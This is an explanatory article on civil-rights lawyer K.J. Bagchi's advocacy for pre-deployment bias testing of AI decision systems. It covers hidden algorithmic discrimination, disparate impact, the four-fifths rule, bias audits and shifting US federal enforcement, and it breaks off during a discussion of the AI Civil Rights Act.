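# K.J. Bagchi on Civil-Rights Accountability and Pre-Deployment Testing of AI

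## K.J. Bagchi's role and the harms at issue

Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi is an American technology-policy lawyer who led the Center for Civil Rights and Technology (the Center) from November 2023 into 2025. Two sister organizations run the Center jointly: the Education Fund and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that over 240 national groups have joined. The Center opened in September 2023 and works on AI, privacy, voting, online platforms, and broadband access.

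Much of Bagchi's work there concerned AI systems that make or inform consequential decisions, meaning those that affect a person's access to work, housing, credit, health care, education, public benefits or liberty. Many of these systems are older and simpler than chatbots, such as scoring formulas, résumé filters and face-matching software. Bagchi holds that these systems already discriminate, that the people who lose out often cannot see it, and that companies should therefore test their systems before using them and answer for the results. He has made the first two claims in his own words, but the detail of the third comes mostly from documents that the Center published while he ran it.

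### Career and public record

Bagchi grew up in Reno, Nevada, and earned a degree in biopsychology at the University of California, Davis, before studying law at Seattle University, according to New America, a Washington think tank. He advised members of the Washington State Senate and worked as legislative counsel for a District of Columbia council member and for Mike Honda, then a Democratic congressman from California. He also ran outreach to Asian American and Pacific Islander voters and small businesses at the Democratic National Committee, according to a profile from LULAC, a Latino civil-rights organization. He rebuilt the technology and telecommunications program at Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, then became senior policy counsel at New America's Open Technology Institute, where he worked on privacy and platform accountability. He and six co-authors wrote *Digital Tools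 for COVID-19 Contact Tracing*, on the equity, privacy and civil-liberties problems of digital contact tracing. He then joined the Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group, and rose to vice president of technology policy. The Leadership Conference announced his appointment to the Center in November 2023.

The American Bazaar, in an article about a 2025 interview with Bagchi, wrongly reports that he joined the Chamber of Progress early that year. The 2023 announcement already lists that job as a past one. It is less clear when he left the Center. He still spoke as its vice president on 29 May 2025. On 23 July, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, whom The Leadership Conference (2025) identified as senior director, gave the Center's response to a White House order on AI procurement. On 18 September, Montoya-Boyer signed a letter from the Center for Civil Rights and Technology (2025) to a House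 subcommittee as vice president. No later post for Bagchi has come to light, and The Leadership Conference's own profile still gives his old title.

There is little on record under Bagchi's own name, and most of it is spoken. The fullest source is The Leadership Conference's *Centering Tech and AI on Civil Rights*, a podcast episode taped in January 2024, about three months after he started the job. In February 2024 he gave a five-minute welcome at a Center conference. In April 2024 he spoke for half an hour on *Encoding Justice* (2024), an episode of the podcast *In AI We Trust?* about deepfakes and elections, privacy, and federal civil-rights action on AI. His best-known example comes from the spring 2025 interview for the podcast *Regulating AI*. He has also made press statements. Tech Policy Press has a contributor profile of him, which suggests he has written for it, but no op-ed by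 him on AI discrimination has surfaced.

The Center's own papers are far more detailed than these interviews, but some are better evidence of Bagchi's own opinions than others. The Center for Civil Rights and Technology's *Snapshot* (2024) lists him among six staff members who assisted, but it summarizes a closed meeting of advocates and states that it is not an agenda they all shared. When The Leadership Conference (2024) sent the Justice Department comments on AI in criminal justice, organizations signed them and Bagchi was a contact for questions. *The Innovation Framework* (2025), the Center's guide for companies that fund, build or use AI, is the closest to a statement of his position. Kasia Chmielinski drafted it and Bagchi was again among the staff who assisted, but in The Leadership Conference's press release for the Framework (2025) he also urged companies to adopt it at once without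 waiting for Congress or the White House. That is good evidence that he supported its general approach, but weaker evidence that he agreed with any particular definition or case study in it.

Bagchi's time in industry shows in how he describes the politics. He said on the January 2024 podcast that trade associations claim to want only clear rules, but also want a lighter burden of compliance and accountability. He still counted himself among the "tech optimists", a term he thought industry had twisted, and recalled that technology let him keep listening to the music his late father had loved.

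### The hidden-harm argument

Bagchi starts his argument from harm that has already happened. He stressed this at the start of the 2025 interview, and the year before he had pointed to facial recognition, state systems that decide who receives public benefits, and software that informs criminal sentences. In a press statement on the Expanding AI Voices Act, a bill to fund AI research at minority-serving colleges, he added that AI systems wrongly deny people job advancement, financial resources, life-saving health care and freedom from incarceration. The statement calls these harms well documented but cites no sources.

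When a job applicant finds a rejection in their inbox at 3 a.m., it is hard to tell whether some system reacted to something on the résumé, Bagchi told an interviewer, according to The American Bazaar. The applicant might infer from the hour that no person was reviewing the application, but not why it was rejected. The reason could have been race, a missing qualification or a filled vacancy.

This matters because, as Bagchi said on the January 2024 podcast, a person who wants to bring a civil-rights claim usually has to show actual harm, and with these tools "you don't know sometimes". People do not complain about a decision they have no reason to suspect, so enforcement that waits for complaints will miss much of the discrimination that occurs. Bagchi left that inference largely implicit and went straight on to the need for regulation. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's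 *AI Civil Rights Act*, a page promoting a bill of that name, makes it explicit, arguing that people often learn of the harm too late to sue, so the law should aim at prevention while keeping the right to sue. Ralph Richard Banks, a law professor quoted in the Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *The Brief* (2026), made the related point that harms in fields such as employment and housing can be hard to detect and hard to put into conventional legal terms.

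Bagchi's conclusion, in the 2025 interview, was that "no system should be used as a basis for a discriminatory result."

Employers hid discrimination from applicants long before computers. A manager who threw away women's applications in 1975, for example, did not tell the applicants. Bagchi's point still holds if it is restated to say that automation can apply one hidden rule to every applicant at once, and may leave no manager or colleague who remembers the decision and could testify about it.

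The Innovation Framework includes figures from Airbnb that show why it is so hard for an individual to see a disparity. In 2020 the lodging platform began measuring how often guests of different races succeeded in booking. Black guests succeeded 91.4 percent of the time and white guests 94.1 percent. Out of every 1,000 attempts by Black guests, about 86 failed, 27 more than would have failed at the white rate. The problem is the same as with the 3 a.m. email. None of the 86 could have known whether they were among those 27, and the great majority of Black guests booked without trouble and had nothing to report. Only Airbnb, which held the records of all the bookings, could see the gap. By 2023 the success rate for every group had passed 94 percent, though some disparity remained. The figures cover a whole marketplace, including hosts, rather than an AI system alone, and the gap does not by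 itself prove what caused it.

The example also shows that the hidden-harm argument cannot establish how common the harm is. If victims cannot see the harm, their silence is not evidence either way, and somebody has to compare many decisions at once to find out. The argument is therefore a strong reason to look, and the Center uses it that way when it calls for testing before deployment.

### Two kinds of discrimination, and how a proxy produces one of them

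The Innovation Framework explains to companies that a "discriminatory result" can take two forms under American law. Disparate treatment means treating similar people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. The Framework's example is a system that ranks job applicants lower because they are women. Disparate impact means that a practice is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. The Framework's example is software that screens out mortgage or rental applicants with criminal convictions. The rule doesn't mention race, but police and courts have treated communities of color more harshly, so more of their members have convictions, regardless of their ability to pay.

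To illustrate the second idea, suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for apartments, and 10 people in the first group and 25 in the second have a conviction. Software that rejects everyone with a conviction applies the same rule to all 200 applicants, but it passes 90 of the first group and 75 of the second. Whether this result is discriminatory depends on whether the landlord can learn enough about a tenant from a conviction to justify the difference, and on whether a less harmful rule would work as well.

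The Framework allows that either kind of difference can have a legitimate reason. For example, a church hiring clergy may set its recruiting software to exclude applicants of other faiths. Bagchi's "no system" sounds more absolute, though the two positions are consistent if "discriminatory" already means "unjustified". The word "result" points toward disparate impact, the branch of law concerned with outcomes regardless of intent. The federal government has since retreated from enforcing it.

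AI systems can produce disparate impact without data on race because they use proxies. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. The Framework's appendix gives the example of a lender that uses ZIP codes as a proxy for wealth. American neighborhoods remain segregated, partly because lenders once refused to serve some of them (redlining), so lending decisions based on ZIP codes reflect that history.

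The Framework's main case comes from health care. An algorithm helped decide which patients should get extra care, and its designers used past health-care costs to measure how sick each patient was. Spending does rise with illness, but it also depends on whether a person can get to a doctor. If one of two equally ill patients has had half as much care because of poor access, that patient has cost half as much, and a system trained on cost will score them as healthier. When the program admits everyone above a given score, the patient with less access has to become sicker than the other to reach it. This happened to Black patients, according to the Framework, and researchers who substituted better indicators of health cut the bias by 84 percent.

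The Framework also states that the algorithm managed care for 200 million Americans, which would be well over half the population and is more plausible for a whole class of similar tools than for one product. The document gives no traceable reference for either figure, and its endnotes skip the note number attached to this case, but the mechanism does not depend on the figures. The Leadership Conference's earlier comments to the Justice Department cited what appears to be the underlying study, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in the journal *Science* in 2019.

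The Framework classifies this case as "unrepresentative data", which is slightly inaccurate. Adding more Black patients to the records would not have helped, because their costs would still have understated their needs. The mistake was choosing to predict costs. This distinction matters for anyone who hopes to fix such systems by collecting more data. It also shows how hard the harm was to detect, since a patient who never got a referral would have needed to know their own score, the formula and the scores of equally sick white patients to discover it.

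Claudia Ruiz, a policy analyst at the Latino civil-rights group UnidosUS, described a similar error on the January 2024 podcast. Researchers at Duke University Hospital were building a system to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, early in children. In its output, Latino children appeared to develop sepsis more slowly than white children. Ruiz said this was because Latino families often waited longer to see a doctor, so the illness was recorded later. The researchers missed this even though they were actively trying to remove bias. Bagchi was a guest on the same episode, but in his own recorded remarks on health care he only names it as a field where AI wrongly denies people treatment.

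### Hiring, housing, credit and policing

The four areas that come up most often in the Center's work differ in how easily the affected person can tell what happened and in how much Bagchi himself has said about them.

Bagchi has addressed hiring more vividly than any other area, and his argument fits best there. Applicants rarely learn who else applied or see how the employer decides, and the employer may not know how its own software works. In *Our Tech, Our Future*, an essay collection the Center published after Bagchi's time there, Charlotte Burrows describes automated systems as gatekeepers that now influence hiring, pay, evaluation and firing. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, warns that these systems can repeat past discrimination because they learn from past decisions. Burrows adds that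 vendors are unlikely to reveal much about how their products work, but that employers should question them anyway and try the tools on their own data. Burrows says these decisions fall hardest on women, religious workers, people of color, older workers and people with disabilities, but gives no rates. At the meeting behind the *Snapshot*, several participants said they did not categorically oppose AI in hiring but objected to careless design and missing accountability.

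Bagchi has said very little about housing. It does not appear in his list of things that AI wrongly denies people, and on the 2024 podcast he mentioned it only as a subject on which the Center worked with colleagues. The conviction screen described above is the Framework's example. The Leadership Conference's 2024 comments cite a 2020 investigation by *The Markup* and *The New York Times* into faulty automated background checks that shut out renters. Faulty checks are a somewhat different problem from biased ones. A report that attributes a stranger's criminal record to an applicant is wrong whatever the applicant's race, and it becomes a civil-rights matter when such errors fall more heavily on one group. A renter who obtains the report can at least dispute such an error, but has nothing to correct if the report is accurate and the rule applied to it is unfair.

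Bagchi's own statement refers to credit as "financial resources", without an example. Maya Wiley, the Leadership Conference's president, was more specific in the Framework's press release, warning of home loans denied to working families who deserve them. According to the *Snapshot*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, has twice confirmed that lenders must explain a refusal even when an algorithm made it. That explanation helps a borrower who wants to correct a mistake, but it does not show whether the lender approved other people with the same finances, and a discrimination claim needs that comparison. For evidence on lending, the coalition cites a 2019 working paper by Robert Bartlett and colleagues on discrimination in online and conventional consumer lending. The notes for credit and insurance are swapped in the 2024 comments.

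For all three areas, the comments list research by title without reporting what it measured. The citations support the claim that serious people have studied the problem, but they don't show how large the differences are or how often AI makes them larger than human decision-makers would have.

Policing differs because people know immediately when they are arrested, though they may not know that a computer suggested their name. Bagchi himself has named facial recognition and sentencing software among his first examples. The 2024 comments, for which he was a contact, refer to false arrests that followed mistaken matches but give no count. The Framework describes one cause of such mistakes. Developers trained some systems mostly on white and male faces, and those systems perform substantially worse on women with darker skin. Bagchi's most concrete case comes from private security. The Federal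 Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition. He raised it on the 2024 podcast to warn listeners against watching only the famous technology companies, since shops and small developers also collect people's data and use it against them.

Systems that forecast crime have a further weakness, because police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where it has occurred. Ruiz illustrated how poor official data can be with a UnidosUS analysis of about ten years of records of people killed by police. Journalists and academics had compiled the records because no complete federal count existed, and UnidosUS used surnames to estimate the ethnicity of the dead. Existing counts had missed nearly a quarter of the Latinos. The estimated rate for Native Americans rose by half, and the rate for Asian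 Americans and Pacific Islanders was nearly six times the one usually cited. These figures are estimates, because surnames are an imperfect proxy for ethnicity, and they measure errors in human record-keeping, not the output of any AI system. Ruiz was concerned about what would follow if developers trained software to predict crime or reoffending on records like these.

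## Testing AI for discrimination before it is used

If applicants and patients cannot see that a system treats them unfairly, someone with access to it has to check. In the Innovation Framework, the Center gives that job to the companies that build and use AI, and wants them to start before the system makes any real decisions. Bagchi supported that timing in The Leadership Conference's press release for the launch, *New Framework from the Center for Civil Rights and Technology*, saying, "Fairness and safety cannot be afterthoughts." He also predicted that companies following the Framework would outdo their foreign competitors. The testing procedure comes from the Framework, which Bagchi assisted on as staff.

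### One hiring tool, from plan to withdrawal

The Framework's ten "pillars" cover an AI product from the first idea to daily use. For example, suppose a software firm plans a tool that scores recorded video job interviews for hotel receptionists, and a hotel chain intends to buy it. The firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer.

The firm first has to decide whether AI suits the task. Under the Framework, it should state what the tool is for and what it cannot do, and refuse to license it for other purposes, so a score meant for hiring receptionists should not be used to hire accountants. Some designs fail at this stage. For example, the Center for Civil Rights and Technology says nobody should build or use a system that screens out applicants with disabilities because of a facial tic unrelated to their qualifications. An earlier white paper from the Center, *Civil Rights Dialogues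 for a More Responsible Tech Sector*, which also credits Bagchi among the staff, warned that an employer may not know that interview software gives a candidate with ADHD a lower score because of how it reads facial expressions.

Suppose the firm therefore drops facial scoring and grades only a transcript of the applicant's answers. Transcription can also introduce errors. The Framework's case study on medical records reports that OpenAI's Whisper made errors in up to 80 percent of transcriptions, and that nearly 40 percent of the inaccuracies were harmful or concerning. It cites a news report and an academic paper, so the two figures may not describe the same recordings, and neither concerns job interviews. Still, if the software transcribes an applicant's accented speech incorrectly, the applicant could lose points for words they never said.

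Next the firm consults people whom the tool could harm, who might include applicants who stammer, people who learned English as adults and the hotel's current receptionists. The Center wants companies to explain the system to these people in terms they understand and to pay them for their time. It cites a 2023 Google Research study in which people with disabilities examined the output of a large language model. They found few openly offensive answers but many that reinforced subtle stereotypes, most of which a filter that searches for slurs would have missed.

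Then the firm checks its data. If it trains the tool on interviews with people hotels later promoted, the tool will learn the managers' preferences. Collecting more interviews of the same kind would not help, just as more patient records would not have fixed the health-care algorithm that predicted costs. The Center accepts that no dataset is perfect and asks companies to match the data to the intended use. It also wants them to train on private personal data only with opt-in consent.

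Before release, the developer assesses the design and the deployer separately assesses how it plans to use the product. Only the hotel chain can answer some questions, such as what score an applicant needs to get an interview and whether a manager will watch the recordings of people who fall short. The Center wants a human to be responsible for decisions about individuals, but the Framework's appendix describes "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a computer even against one's own judgment. A manager who approves every recommendation adds little protection, so the chain should compare the final decisions as well as the scores.

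Both companies test again after release. The chain checks whether unjustified harm occurred and reports its findings, which the firm uses to re-examine its design. The firm also shows the people it consulted what it built. Someone outsiders can identify must have the power to pause the tool, and people it has harmed need some form of recourse. If the companies cannot mitigate a harm, the Center says they should move to withdraw the system.

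### Impact assessments, bias tests and audits

The Framework uses "assessment", "testing" and "audit" without defining them. These are different procedures, and a company that has done one may still know little about what the others would find.

| Procedure | What goes in | Who does it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The system's purpose, data, likely harms and planned safeguards | The developer for the design, the deployer for its own use | A written review that supports a decision to proceed, change the system or stop |
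| Bias test | The system's outputs for many applicants, with the group each belongs to | Anyone with access to the system and suitable data | Pass rates or error rates for each group |
| Independent audit | The system, its test results and the company's records | Someone other than the developer or deployer | Outside findings on how the system performs and whether the company's account is accurate |

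An impact assessment might record that the hotel tool grades speech and that some applicants stammer, but the firm would need a bias test to find out how many points those applicants lose.

The design of a bias test also limits what it can find. In a matched-pair test, the tester submits the same interview answers twice and changes only one detail, such as the applicant's name. A consistent change in score must come from that detail, so the method is good at detecting disparate treatment. But it can miss disparate impact. If the tool deducts points for gaps in employment, both members of each pair lose the same points, and the test shows no difference even if the deduction falls mostly on women who took time off to raise children. To detect that, the tester needs to run a realistic pool of applicants through the tool and compare the share of each group that gets through.

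### The four-fifths rule

The Framework has no numerical pass mark for that comparison. It recommends automated monitoring with thresholds set in advance, but leaves companies to choose them.

One available benchmark is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the version in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) regulations, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally treat a result below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity that the employer may have to justify.

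Suppose the hotel tool advances 100 of 200 applicants from one group and 35 of 100 from another. The rates are 50 percent and 35 percent, a ratio of 0.70. If the tool made no distinction between the groups, a gap that wide would appear by chance only about twice in a hundred trials, so the hotel has good reason to investigate.

Suppose a small hotel tests the tool and advances 10 of 20 applicants from one group and 7 of 20 from the other. The ratio is still 0.70, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about half the time. With one more successful applicant from the second group, the ratio would be exactly 0.80 and the tool would pass. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines allow agencies to look at results over a longer period, or at results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. Agencies may also count a gap smaller than one-fifth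 if it is both statistically and practically significant.

A low ratio does not prove that a tool is discriminatory, because under the guidelines the employer can still justify the tool with a validity study, for instance by showing that people with higher scores do better at the job or that the test closely resembles the work. The employer should also look for an alternative that works about as well and has less adverse impact. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, reduces the inquiry to one question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The answer can depend on how the employer uses the score. The guidelines treat cutoffs and rankings separately, and evidence that justifies rejecting applicants below a minimum score may not justify ranking everyone above it.

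The guidelines do not cover age or disability discrimination, so the four-fifths rule does not apply to the candidate with ADHD. Under the guidelines, agencies will also usually not examine the separate parts of a hiring process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. Agencies could therefore miss a biased interview tool if managers happened to offset its effect later.

The rule's official standing is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, while acknowledging that they were still in effect. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.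 The rescission is on the agency's regulatory agenda, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes as a statement of intent that does not change existing law. Rescission would not repeal Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, and Congress wrote disparate impact into that statute in 1991. Companies could still use the rule's arithmetic without the guidelines, but they may soon have no federal rule to cite.

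### What Airbnb's figures measure

The four-fifths rule can make a real disparity look trivial even in a large sample, as the Framework's Airbnb case shows. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) defines booking success as the share of guests whose reservations are confirmed after they click "Reserve". Fortune (2022) reported that the rates of 91.4 percent for Black guests and 94.1 percent for white guests come from a random sample of 750,000 requests made in 2021.

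Dividing Black guests' success rate of 91.4 percent by white guests' 94.1 percent gives 0.97, far above the four-fifths threshold. But 8.6 percent of Black guests' attempts failed, against 5.9 percent of white guests', so Black guests failed about 1.46 times as often. When nearly everyone succeeds, the ratio of success rates will be close to one almost regardless of who fails. With white guests at 94.1 percent, the success rate for Black guests could have dropped to about 75.3 percent before crossing the threshold, and they would then have failed more than four times as often as white guests.

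The same choice affects how much progress Airbnb appears to have made. By 2023 the rates had risen to 94.8 percent for Black guests and 96.2 percent for white guests, according to the travel-news site Skift. The gap had narrowed by roughly half, from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. Both groups benefited from lower failure rates, but Black guests still failed about 1.37 times as often as white guests, so most of the relative disadvantage remained.

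When a hiring tool rejects most applicants, two groups can have almost identical rejection rates even though their selection rates differ considerably in relative terms. If the tool advances 2 percent of one group and 1.5 percent of another, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.75, while their rejection rates are 98 and 98.5 percent. A company should report both rates and the number of people they are based on.

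Neither rate includes people who give up before the measurement begins. A guest who expects to be turned down may never click "Reserve", and an applicant with a disability may close the browser after learning that software will score the interview.

### Objections to bias testing

Critics of bias testing point out that reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to the hotel, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second are qualified. A tool that made no mistakes would advance 60 and 40, a ratio of 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. To advance 50 from each group, it would have to reject ten qualified people from the first and accept ten unqualified people from the second.

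An imperfect tool creates a further conflict. Suppose it advances 45 qualified and 15 unqualified people from the first group, and 30 qualified and 10 unqualified from the second. In both groups, it advances three-quarters of the qualified applicants, and three-quarters of those it advances are qualified. Yet it advances 37.5 percent of the unqualified applicants in the first group and about 17 percent in the second. No adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups while the tool makes mistakes and the groups have different shares of qualified members.

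This is a good argument against treating any one number as proof of fairness, but a weaker one against testing, because the company has to choose between these errors whether or not it measures them. The company should also ask how it decided who was qualified. If it used past managers' ratings, the difference between 60 and 40 may itself reflect bias. It should choose its measure in the impact assessment, before it sees any results, so that it cannot pick whichever one makes the tool look best. The Center asks companies to look for "unjustified" differences, but the Framework does not specify which measure to use.

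Testing by group also requires knowing who belongs to which group, which is in tension with the Center's advice to collect as little personal data as possible. The Framework gives Apple's digital identity cards as an example of one way to handle this. To learn whether identity checks fail more often for some groups, Apple asks users to volunteer data such as age, sex and apparent skin tone, and combines it in a form that protects individuals. But people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Airbnb instead inferred race from first names and profile photos. That makes sense for studying hosts, who see the same names and photos, but it would be a poor guide to how an applicant identifies.

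The Trump administration objects to the data collection itself. A proposed rule from the EEOC (2026) would end the reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the agency argued the requirement might promote discrimination. Those reports count employees rather than applicants, so they could not have supplied the hotel's pass rates. Testing would suffer more if employers no longer had to follow the Uniform Guidelines' separate requirement to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each group.

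The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and argues that looking for disparities pushes employers to discriminate. It reasons that nearly every hiring practice disadvantages some group, so an employer who measures will find a gap and feel pressure to use race to close it. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders replied that the Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the office's opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

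Testing before release avoids part of New Haven's problem. The city discarded results that firefighters had already earned, whereas a developer that finds a gap in trial data can change its tool before it scores any applicants. That would not fully satisfy the Office, which also counts race-neutral changes as discrimination when their purpose is to alter the racial balance. A company can better answer that objection when the change also makes the tool more accurate, as replacing health costs with better measures of health did. Airbnb says it also made general changes, showing pending requests more prominently to hosts so that fewer went unanswered and making it easier for guests to build up reviews.

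A tool that passes the developer's test can still fail when the hotel uses it, because the hotel may set a different cutoff or have a different applicant pool. Suppose that with a low cutoff the tool advances 90 percent of one group and 81 percent of another, for a ratio of 0.90. With a higher cutoff, the same tool might advance 20 percent and 12 percent of the same applicants, for a ratio of 0.60. The EEOC recognized this problem in its 2023 guidance on AI hiring tools. According to a summary on the legal-news site JD Supra, the agency looked to a tool's effect on the employer's own applicants, whatever evidence the vendor had from other workplaces. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* reported that the agency has since taken the guidance off its website.

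The Center would require both companies to test before and after release, but the Framework leaves the exact division of responsibility to later work. A hotel with 40 applicants, for example, cannot learn much from its own results. The developer could pool results from many hotels, but only if the hotels collect demographic data and agree to share it. If neither company has a duty to arrange this, each can reasonably say the other was better placed to find the problem.

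Outside auditors could check both companies' work, but an auditor who depends on a company for payment and access has reason to go easy on it. The Framework encourages companies to give third parties access for audits but doesn't specify who should choose or pay the auditors. Civil-rights groups are unlikely to do the audits themselves. After workshops with technology companies between 2021 and 2023, before Bagchi joined, the Center for Civil Rights and Technology concluded that advocates "are not auditors or consultants" and often lack the capacity to monitor whether companies keep their promises. It also found that neither advocates nor companies had an agreed standard of practice for preventing these harms, which leaves auditors with a lot of discretion over what counts as a pass.

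Publishing the results would help because others could check the auditor's arithmetic and choice of measure. Husch Blackwell notes that New York City already requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission independent bias audits every year and publish the results. The Framework proposes that companies build systems that advocates and regulators can test for themselves, which would make the public less dependent on an auditor the company had hired.

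## Who would enforce the rules

The Innovation Framework is voluntary, so a hotel chain that ignores it breaks no law. Testing becomes a duty only if another rule requires it or makes the chain liable for discrimination that a test would have caught. There are five main ways to do this in the United States.

| Route | Who acts | What triggers action | Remedy | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
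| Conditions on government AI | The agency using the system | A plan to use AI in a high-stakes decision | The agency fixes the system, stops using it or ends the contract | In force, with weaker civil-rights terms |
| Existing civil-rights law | Federal regulators | A complaint or the regulator's own inquiry | A settlement or court order | Regulators are abandoning disparate impact |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), states and individuals | Discrimination or a missing audit | Penalties, damages and court orders | In committee |
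| State and city law | Mostly state and city officials | Varies by law | Mostly fines and court orders | In force in several places, under federal attack |
| Private lawsuits | The person harmed | Evidence of discrimination | Back pay, damages or a change in practice | Available but expensive |

### Conditions on the government's own AI

The White House can set rules for federal agencies' AI without waiting for Congress. Its budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), drafted rules that called for impact assessments before deployment, real-world testing, independent evaluation and remedies for people harmed. A coalition of civil-rights groups supported the draft in *Leadership Conference OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments* (2023), which lists Bagchi as a contact for questions. The coalition's main worry was that an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements. It wanted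 waivers to expire, and it wanted agencies to publish them and let people ask for reconsideration. It also asked OMB to explain what test results would count as "fair".

OMB issued the final memo, M-24-10, in March 2024. Agencies had until that December to check "rights-impacting" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide benefits, for unfair differences between groups. They had to stop using any system that did not meet the memo's requirements unless they had a waiver or an extension. Agencies also had to notify people when AI led to a decision against them.

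In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, offer human review or an appeal, and stop using any that do not comply. Chief AI officers can still grant waivers. But the new memo drops the separate duty to look for and reduce unfair differences between groups, and the duty to notify people of adverse decisions. Dropping the notice requirement weakens the right to appeal, since people who don't know that AI was involved have less reason to challenge a decision. In the Center's response, *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, communications manager Mariah Wildgen credited the memo with reaffirming trust, safety and fairness but objected to the loss of explicit language on civil-rights enforcement and transparency.

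Agencies can also bind their suppliers by contract. The Leadership Conference's *The Center for Civil Rights and Technology's Comments to OMB* (2024), for which Bagchi was again a contact, asked agencies to require third-party audits, prompt reports of harm and access to a vendor's data and models. Vendors that missed agreed benchmarks could face penalties, termination or legal action. The coalition expected these terms to spread because the government is a large customer. But neither memo gives a person harmed by a system the right to sue, so the agency that chose the system is also the main enforcer of the rules. The rules also miss many important decisions, since state and local governments make most decisions about public benefits, as the coalition pointed out in 2023.

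### Federal agencies and disparate impact

Federal regulators can apply existing discrimination law to AI. The EEOC covers jobs, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) covers housing, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau covers credit. In a typical employment case, a rejected applicant files a charge, and the EEOC investigates and then seeks a settlement or sues.

This route had produced little even before the Trump administration returned. Experts interviewed in Amanda Ottaway's *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action On AI Bias* (2025) knew of no case in which the EEOC had sued over the disparate impact of an AI tool. The agency did settle a disparate-treatment case in 2023, when the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 over software that allegedly rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. That case involved a discriminatory rule written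 into the software, which a system that works through proxies would not contain.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He argued in the order that the doctrine treats unequal outcomes as nearly conclusive proof of discrimination, even where everyone had the same opportunity, and so pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. He called this contrary to merit and the Constitution.

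Civil-rights advocates reply that without disparate impact, people would have to prove intent, which is close to impossible with software. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), written after Bagchi's time at the Center, adds that an intent standard would reward companies for not knowing what their systems do. The designers of the health-care algorithm that predicted costs, for example, could have harmed Black patients without meaning to. The order also overstates how conclusive a disparity is, since an employer can still justify the practice. Its argument about the pressure on employers is stronger, because proving a justification is expensive and some may prefer to adjust the numbers.

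The regulators have since acted on the order:

- **Employment.** In September 2025 the EEOC told staff to close remaining charges that rested only on disparate impact. It later moved to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.
- **Credit.** In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to declare that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims.
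- **Housing.** In January 2026 HUD proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts.

None of these steps repeals a statute. Title VII still covers disparate impact in employment, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it in housing, so individuals can still sue under both. They can't sue for disparate impact under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organizations receiving federal money, because the Court ruled in 2001 that only the government can enforce the disparate-impact rules under it. The Justice Department repealed its own version of those rules in December 2025.

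Adam Klein, a lawyer for employees, told Ottaway that cuts to the enforcement agencies would matter more than the order. If he is right, a future president could revoke the order in a day but would need much longer to rebuild the staff.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

The AI Civil Rights Act is the most complete proposal for binding rules. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in September 2024. It never left committee (Government Executive, 2025), and Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York reintroduced it on 2 December 2025.

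The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* would prohibit developers and deployers from selling or using an algorithm in a way that discriminates in consequential decisions, including by disparate impact. Once someone shows that an algorithm affects groups differently, the company would have to prove that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose. It would still lose if an alternative could serve that purpose with less effect on the group. Courts would normally treat the algorithm as a single practice, so a rejected applicant would not have to identify which part of the code caused the difference.

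Under the bill, the developer of the hotel interview tool and the hotel chain would each have to consider whether harm was plausible before the tool was used. A company that decided it was plausible would have to hire an independent auditor. Otherwise, it would send the FTC its reasons. Once the tool was in use, the chain would check for harm every year, bring in an auditor if it found any, and send the developer a summary. Both companies would have to take reasonable steps to fix the problems and publish summaries of their full evaluations.

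This would stop each company from leaving the testing to the other. But a company still makes the first judgment about whether it needs an audit, and it pays the auditor. The bill bars auditors with a financial interest in the company, other than routine audit fees.

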